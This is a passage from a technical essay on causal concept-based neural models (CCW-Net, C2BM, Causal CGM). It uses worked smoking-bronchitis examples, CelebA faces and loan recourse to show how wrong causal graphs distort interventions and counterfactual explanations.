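- **Sufficiency:** the effects of the present concepts, each measured alone, should add up to the correct output.
- **Independence:** the effects of all the concepts should add up to the total effect, without interactions.
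- **Presence:** each present concept should carry at least an equal share of the total.

Necessity is an odd requirement for a model that people might want to ask what-if questions, because the necessity loss trains the model to ignore do-interventions on absent concepts, and the graph models rely on such interventions to answer those questions. In a driving task, for example, exactly one of "left", "right" and "straight" is present. The model has to keep steering right on a right-hand bend when someone switches on "left", and keep steering left on a left-hand bend when someone switches on "right". In both cases the attention layer receives "left" and "right" together but must give opposite answers, which it can do only if the vectors contain extra information about the bend. This may be why the losses raised the share of the effect carried by present concepts when each concept had 16 numbers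 (by 8.1 points for aircraft control and 11.8 for driving) but made little difference when each had one (−0.9 and +2.4).

Independence conflicts with rules like the one for hiring, which requires an applicant to be qualified and have a pointy nose. Each concept alone has an effect of zero, so the separate effects add up to zero, but an applicant with both is hired. To satisfy the loss, the vector for "qualified" would have to encode whether the nose is pointy, which is leakage again.

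The table shows the share of the effect that passes through the concepts present. The comparison model is a flat CBM for the bird task and CW-Net, an earlier wrapper by Kenny and colleagues, for the two control tasks.

| Share through present concepts (%) | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without the four losses | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5 | 88.1 | 50.0 |
| Driving | 89.8 | 87.5 | 33.1 |
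| Birds | – | 91.3 | 41.6 |

Most of the difference comes from the architecture rather than the losses. CW-Net's shares are what one would expect if the effect were spread evenly over all the concepts, since two of four are present in the aircraft task and one of three in the driving task. Yet its concept predictions are correct more than 90% of the time in the aircraft task and 90% in the driving task. On driving, CCW-Net's high share came with a higher mean squared error, 0.042 compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net. With 16 numbers per concept, CCW-Net's error fell to 0.0025, but its share fell to 75.3%.

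For birds, the test sets one concept at a time to absent and records how much the output changes. The flat CBM looks bad here because concepts missing from the picture account for 58.4% of the effect, but that share is large mainly because there are so many of them. On average, only about 7 of the 112 concepts are present, so an absent concept accounts for about 0.6% of the effect and a present one for about 6%.

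In the aircraft figures, a high share shows that absent concepts have little influence, but not that present concepts influence the output only through what their names mean. The task is to follow another plane, and every case includes either "lead pursuit" or "lag pursuit" and either "climb" or "dive". To measure the effect of "climb", the researchers compare cases that differ in the type of pursuit and record how far the vector for "climb" moves the output. The label "climb" is the same in all these cases, so the movement comes from whatever else the vector contains. That could be the steepness of the climb or something unrelated to climbing.

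The researchers also added a meaningless placebo concept. In the aircraft task, it carried 98.2% of the effect without the four losses and still carried 28.2% with them. Both versions predicted the real concepts correctly more than 95% of the time and controlled the aircraft about equally well. This is the clearest evidence that a model's concepts and outputs can both be accurate with hardly any connection between them. Wrong labels had a similar but smaller effect. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the share carried by present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, while accuracy on the pursuit concepts only fell from 96.4% to 96.2%.

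### Measuring the arrows

The researchers call it a natural extension to measure the effect of each node in a concept graph. Their method for dividing an effect among concepts, which changes them one at a time and averages over every order, would also work for the equations of C2BM. Take two patients:

| | P(S) | Weight for smokers | Weight for non-smokers | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.54 |
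| Patient 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

The two patients' probabilities of bronchitis differ by 0.42. Starting from patient 1, changing the probability of smoking to 0.2 lowers the result by 0.18, to 0.36, and then changing the weights accounts for the other 0.24. If the weights are changed first, they account for 0.36 and smoking for 0.06. Averaged over the two orders, smoking accounts for 0.12 and the weights for 0.30, so 29% of the difference comes through the arrow from smoking to bronchitis. The rest comes from the image through the embedding.

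Averaging this figure over many pairs of patients would show which arrows a trained C2BM depends on. Repeating the calculation with the spoiled graphs would show whether the hypernetworks had learned to cancel the false arrows or were using them to make predictions. The accuracy scores cannot distinguish these two cases. A cancelled false arrow misleads only the people who read the graph, while one in use also passes a doctor's correction on to the wrong concept.

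## Counterfactual explanations when the graph is wrong

A doctor sets the smoking concept in a network to "no" for her patient, and the predicted probability of breathlessness falls. This shows her how the network responds to the change. She may also want to know whether the patient would breathe more easily if he had never smoked, which depends on his lungs, not on the network. People ask both questions in the same words, and a concept graph seems to answer both. If the graph is wrong about the world, the answer about the network is still right because the network computes along that graph, but the answer about the patient may be badly wrong.

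### From what happened to what would have happened

Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals has three steps: abduction, action and prediction. We can use it to ask, for example, whether a patient who smokes, has bronchitis and is breathless would be breathless if she had not smoked.

The procedure needs structural equations as well as the chain S → B → D. Let the background factors U_B and U_D be independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A smoker has bronchitis if U_B is below 0.6, and a non-smoker if it is below 0.3. A person with bronchitis is breathless if U_D is below 0.8, and a person without it if U_D is below 0.1.

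1. **Abduction:** infer the background factors from what happened. The patient smokes and has bronchitis, so her U_B is below 0.6. She is also breathless, so her U_D is below 0.8.
2. **Action:** set smoking to false and cut any arrows into it.
3. **Prediction:** recompute everything downstream with the same background factors. She still has bronchitis if U_B is below 0.3, which has a probability of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and in that case she is still breathless. Without bronchitis, she is breathless with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.56.

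For a person chosen at random, the probability under do(S = 0) is 0.31. Hers is higher because her history suggests that she is prone to both conditions.

Other equations fit the same data but give different answers. Suppose a non-smoker has bronchitis if U_B is above 0.7, and a person without bronchitis is breathless if U_D is above 0.9. Then this patient would certainly have been well. Across all the equations that fit the chain, the answer can be anywhere from 0 to 0.56.

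### An encoder in place of abduction

Causal CGM uses the same three steps but performs abduction differently. Dominici and colleagues describe this step as finding exogenous variables that are consistent with the observed concepts. In their equation, however, the encoder computes the exogenous embeddings from the image without using the observed concepts.

This is exact for a question about the network. The embeddings are the background factors that the network used, so nothing has to be inferred. But it causes two problems for a question about the patient.

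One is that the image may not contain the relevant background. If the x-ray is uninformative, a network that has learned the chain gives every non-smoker a 0.31 probability of breathlessness. It gives the patient above the same probability, because it doesn't use the fact that she developed bronchitis and became breathless.

The other problem is that an image shows the effects of the concepts. In the earlier example, C2BM gave bronchitis a probability of about 0.9 for a smoker whose x-ray showed thickened airway walls, and 0.7 for a non-smoker with the same x-ray. Suppose the patient smokes and the doctor sets smoking to false. The network still uses the original x-ray, so its answer drops from 0.9 to 0.7, which is right for a non-smoker whose x-ray looks like this. But if this patient had never smoked, her airways might have looked normal. If the thickening reflects only bronchitis, the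 equations above give a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 that she would still have had bronchitis, and no other equations that fit the chain give more.

The same problem affects averages. If every x-ray clearly showed whether the patient had bronchitis, changing the value for smoking would not change the network's prediction. The network's estimate of the average effect of smoking on bronchitis would then be zero, even though its graph is right and the true effect is 0.30. Chen and Zhao's circuit avoids this problem because it computes do-interventions from the label probabilities without using the image.

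### One arrow reversed

Suppose the graph is wrong. The chain S → B → D and the fork S ← B → D fit the same labels equally well, as explained earlier. In the chain, setting smoking to true gives breathlessness a probability of 0.52, and setting it to false gives 0.31, so the effect of smoking is 0.21. In the fork, setting smoking cuts the arrow from bronchitis to smoking, so the probability of breathlessness stays at 0.415 either way and the effect is zero.

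The reversal changes the counterfactual for the breathless smoker even more. In the fork, smoking has no descendants, so she would certainly still be breathless if she had not smoked. In the chain, the probability that she would still be breathless is at most 0.56 whatever the equations, so getting this one arrow wrong puts the answer outside the range that unknown equations allow.

Some answers, such as the effect of bronchitis on breathlessness (0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70), are the same in both graphs. The table extends the comparison to other errors, on the assumption that the chain is the true graph and each model learns its probabilities from unlimited, correct labels.

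| Graph used by the model | Effect of smoking on breathlessness | Effect of bronchitis on breathlessness | P(D) on learning that someone smokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S → B → D (true) | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| S ← B → D | 0 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| S ← B ← D | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
| S → B ← D | 0 | 0 | 0.415 |
| B → D, with S unconnected | 0 | 0.70 | 0.415 |
| S → B → D, plus S → D | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The last column concerns evidence rather than action, so it stays correct if the wrong graph belongs to the same Markov equivalence class as the true one. A model can therefore update well after a correction and still produce bad advice about smoking.

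### Missing arrows, extra arrows and hidden causes

A missing arrow removes the effects that pass along it. It can also distort the estimated effect along another arrow, even when that other arrow is correct. In the earlier variation where smoking also affects breathlessness directly, giving everyone bronchitis would make 75% of them breathless. A model without that direct arrow predicts 80%, the rate among people who already have bronchitis, which is higher because more of them smoke.

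Adding an arrow to an otherwise correct graph changes none of the model's answers, as long as the arrow creates no cycle and there are enough labels. For example, if the model's graph adds S → D to the true chain, the labels show that smoking makes no difference to breathlessness once bronchitis is known, so the extra arrow has no influence. But the extra arrow also gives the model more probabilities to estimate, so with few labels the model might treat a chance difference as an effect.

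De Felice and colleagues take the opposite approach, scoring graphs with a distance that penalises false arrows more than missing ones. Whether a false arrow is more harmful than a missing one depends on why it is there. It does little damage if it duplicates an indirect effect, but can do a lot if it stands in for a hidden common cause.

In the earlier example without a column for smoking, an arrow from bronchitis to lung cancer makes the model treat a 2.7-point difference in cancer risk as an effect of bronchitis. The model still correctly predicts a 7.0% risk of cancer for a patient found to have bronchitis, as long as it is used on the same kind of patients as in training.

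### What if the face wore lipstick?

Dominici and colleagues illustrate counterfactuals with a face from CelebA. Causal CGM classifies it as smiling, with high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth, but not attractive and without lipstick or heavy makeup. When they set "wearing lipstick" to true, "attractive" and "heavy makeup" also become true.

This result is puzzling because, in the graph they discuss alongside it, the network predicts lipstick from attractiveness. That graph has no cycles, so changing lipstick can't change attractiveness. In their appendix, they repeat the example but don't explain the discrepancy or say which version of the model produced the example. They do list the rules for both versions, the one that learned its graph and the one that received it from GRaSP.

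The example fits the GRaSP version much better:

- In the GRaSP version, attractiveness follows from lipstick, and heavy makeup follows from the two together. The rules also reproduce every value in the original description of the face.
- In the learned version, a smiling face with high cheekbones would normally have heavy makeup from the start, and the original face does not.

After the change to lipstick, the GRaSP rules would also give the face wavy hair and an oval shape, but the example shows neither. The embeddings can override the rules for a particular photograph, though, so the example most likely still comes from the GRaSP version, while the graph beside it comes from the other version.

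Both versions were trained on the same photographs, and each version's explanations correctly describe how that version works. Yet changing "lipstick" changes "attractive" in one version but can't in the other.

The GRaSP direction is more plausible for this pair as a claim about the world. "Attractive" records an annotator's opinion of a photograph, which lipstick can influence, but that opinion can't affect whether the person was wearing lipstick. The change to heavy makeup is harder to believe because putting on lipstick doesn't add foundation or eye shadow. People who wear all three have probably decided to dress up, and the graph omits this common cause. The example presents both changes in the same way, so a user can't tell the plausible effect from the doubtful one.

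### Whether a model needs the true graph

Dominici and colleagues don't need the true graph, because their counterfactuals are about the model. A second training run can produce a different graph, which they compare to an ordinary network learning different weights when it is retrained. They see no single true graph to recover, so they consider it irrelevant whether the data could identify one.

De Felice and colleagues require the model's structure to match causes in the world. They consider the graph and approximate equations enough for reliable interventions, and leave counterfactuals to future work.

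The first position suits an auditor checking the model, and the second suits a patient deciding whether to quit smoking, but both have a weakness. *Causal Concept Graph Models* uses the example "What if I would wear lipstick?", a question that might come from the person in the photograph, who would naturally take the answer to be about her face. The claim about reliable interventions is too strong. The x-ray example shows that even a network with the true graph can underestimate an effect, because its embeddings contain evidence of the concept it is predicting.

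### Advice that has to work

Suppose a bank's classifier refuses an applicant a loan and she asks what to change. If she acts on the advice, her circumstances change first, and then the classifier assesses her again. The advice works only if the bank has correctly predicted both how her circumstances will change and how the classifier will then assess her.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*. They treat advice to a rejected loan applicant as a do-intervention, use Pearl's three steps to work out how the applicant's other features would respond, and choose the action that takes the least effort and would lead to approval. A more common approach is to look for the most similar applicant who would get the loan, as if each feature could change alone.

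They prove that, in general, nobody can guarantee such advice without knowing the true structural equations, unless the features to be changed affect no others. The proof uses two causal models with the same graph:

- X₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- X₂ is always 0 when X₁ is 0. When X₁ is 1, X₂ is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- X₃ depends on X₁, X₂ and a background factor U₃, which is a random whole number from 0 to, say, 10.

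If X₁ and X₂ differ, both models set X₃ to 0 when U₃ is 0 and to 1 otherwise. If X₁ and X₂ are equal, model A sets X₃ to U₃ and model B sets it to 10 − U₃. Since U₃ and 10 − U₃ are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10, no data, even from a randomised experiment, can distinguish the models.

An applicant with X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0 and X₃ = 0 must have U₃ = 0. If she changed X₁ to 0, X₂ would still be 0, so X₃ would be 0 in model A and 10 in model B. If the bank requires X₃ to be at least 5, the advice to change X₁ works only in model B.

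Karimi and colleagues propose two ways to give advice that will probably work. One assumes that each feature is a function of its parents plus normally distributed noise, and averages over many functions that fit the data. The classifier's expected score must exceed 0.5 by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. If the score's standard deviation is 0.1 and the margin is two standard deviations, the expected score must reach 0.7.

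The other method requires no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant, not the effect on her in particular. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic loan data, the researchers report that relying on a single estimated model often led to advice that failed or required larger changes than necessary.

Both methods assume that the graph is known. If an arrow in the graph is backwards, a larger margin offers no real protection, because the method averages only over equations that fit the wrong graph. A clinic that used the chain when the fork was correct would promise smokers an average improvement of 21 points from quitting, when quitting would give them no improvement.

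### Redrawing the photograph

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* explains an opaque image classifier, which has no concept nodes for a user to set. A causal model computes how a person's other features would change along with a given concept, and an image generator redraws the photograph to match. The classifier then classifies the new image. Although the method is meant to explain a model, it requires a graph of the world, because the world determines which features change together.

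In one example, the classifier judges a woman to be young. The researchers set the concept "young" to false, which does not by itself change the classifier's verdict. In their graph, age affects grey hair and glasses. The classifier still judges the redrawn woman young if she has neither, but old if she has at least one. The probability that its verdict changes is therefore the probability that age would have given her grey hair or glasses, which they calculate as 0.121.

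They repeated the calculation for all the structural equations that fit their graph and data, which gives a range of results. They also repeated it for a model in which the concepts don't affect each other. The table also includes two averages over groups of photographs. One is the effect of making people old, averaged over those the classifier judges to be young. The other is the effect of adding makeup, averaged over young women who aren't wearing any and whom a second classifier judges to be unattractive.

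| Probability that the verdict changes | One woman made old | Young people made old | Women given makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen set of equations | 0.121 | 0.972 | 0.410 |
| All equations that fit the graph | 0.121–0.138 | 0.970–0.973 | 0.401–0.442 |
| No arrows between concepts | 0 | 0.966 | 0.353 |

In every case, removing the arrows moves the answer outside the range. The ranges cover uncertainty about the equations but not about the graph, so a narrow range is no evidence that the graph is right. The graph determines the whole answer for the woman in the first column, but it hardly matters for young people as a group, because the classifier nearly always responds to the visible signs of age themselves.

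The researchers did not test reversed arrows, although they discuss doubtful ones. A language model helped choose the directions, and the graph includes an arrow from gender to smiling. They consider that arrow acceptable if social expectations lead women and men to smile differently, but not if the link comes from how people selected the photographs. Age and gender are also related in the data, but the researchers assumed that selection explained this and left out the arrow.

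Some explanations barely depend on the graph. Grey hair affects no other concept in it, so setting grey hair to true changes only the hair. This changed the prediction from young to old for 32% of the people it was applied to (58% of the men and 18% of the women). Errors in the other arrows would not change these figures, but the figures depend on the image generator, which drew grey hair less convincingly than other features.

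### Reporting every answer the data allow

If several graphs are consistent with the labels, a model could report the effect under each. In the chain's equivalence class, the effect of smoking on breathlessness is 0.21 in one graph and 0 in the other two. The effect of bronchitis on breathlessness is 0.70 in two graphs and 0 in the third.

This doesn't require listing every graph. To calculate the average effect of a concept, one needs to know only its parents, because comparing cases in which the parents have the same values removes the influence of everything upstream:

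P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, parents) · P(parents)

Smoking is connected only to bronchitis, so it either has no parents, which gives an effect of 0.21, or has bronchitis as its parent, which gives zero. A concept with ten undirected edges has at most 1,024 possible sets of parents, which a computer can check quickly.

The list also shows which piece of knowledge would narrow down the possible effects. If a doctor rules out an arrow from bronchitis to smoking, only the chain remains, so the effect must be 0.21. C2BM's pipeline discards this information once the language model has voted on the undirected edges, so a user never learns that an effect depended on, say, six votes out of ten.

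Reporting the whole class gives a complete list only if the discovery algorithm found the right edges and the table has a column for every common cause. The list may also barely narrow the answer to an individual counterfactual. For example, the breathless smoker's probability of still being breathless is between 0 and 0.56 under the chain, and 1 under the other two graphs.

Dominici and colleagues report one quantity as a range: the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the chance that an effect would occur with a given cause and not without it. For smoking and breathlessness, the do-probabilities of 0.52 and 0.31 put it between 0.21 and 0.52, but their plots show only the upper end. A reader who took 0.52 as the strength of the connection would overestimate the average effect of smoking, which is 0.21, by a factor of 2.5, even with the right graph.

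### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

An equivalence class doesn't cover hidden common causes, but a sensitivity analysis can. It asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to account for an apparent effect. If bronchitis has no effect on cancer, and a hidden cause raises the risk of cancer by the same amount in people with and without bronchitis, then

difference in cancer = (difference in how common the cause is) × (its effect on cancer)

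Smoking is 30 percentage points more common among people with bronchitis than among people without it, and it raises the risk of cancer by 9 points. The product, 0.30 × 0.09 = 0.027, accounts for the whole 2.7-point difference in cancer risk between the two groups.

A doctor without data on smoking could use the same formula with her own estimates. If she thought that any hidden cause with an effect of 9 points could be at most 10 points more common among people with bronchitis, it could explain at most 0.9 points. She would wrongly attribute the remaining 1.8 points to bronchitis. The analysis makes her assumption explicit, but it can't show whether it is true.

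### What an experiment settles

An experiment can determine the arrow directions that the labels leave ambiguous. Suppose researchers randomly assign some patients a treatment that cures bronchitis and has no other effect. If the chain is correct, breathlessness will fall but smoking will not change. If the fork is correct, both will fall. If the reversed chain is correct, only smoking will fall. This experiment therefore distinguishes all three graphs, whereas an experiment on smoking would distinguish the chain from the other two but not the fork from the reversed chain.

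For faces, the experiment would be cheap. Researchers could photograph the same people with and without lipstick, in random order, and ask annotators who see only one version of each person to judge attractiveness. This would directly test the arrow from lipstick to attractiveness and show whether annotators label lipstick alone as heavy makeup.

Experiments can't settle every counterfactual question, as Karimi and colleagues prove with two models. Even after an experiment has confirmed the chain, the answer for the breathless smoker could still be anywhere between 0 and 0.56. Narrowing that range takes knowledge about individuals. If smoking never protects anyone from bronchitis, and bronchitis never relieves anyone's breathlessness, the equations that give lower answers are ruled out and the answer is 0.56. A doctor might accept both assumptions, but neither is in the graph.
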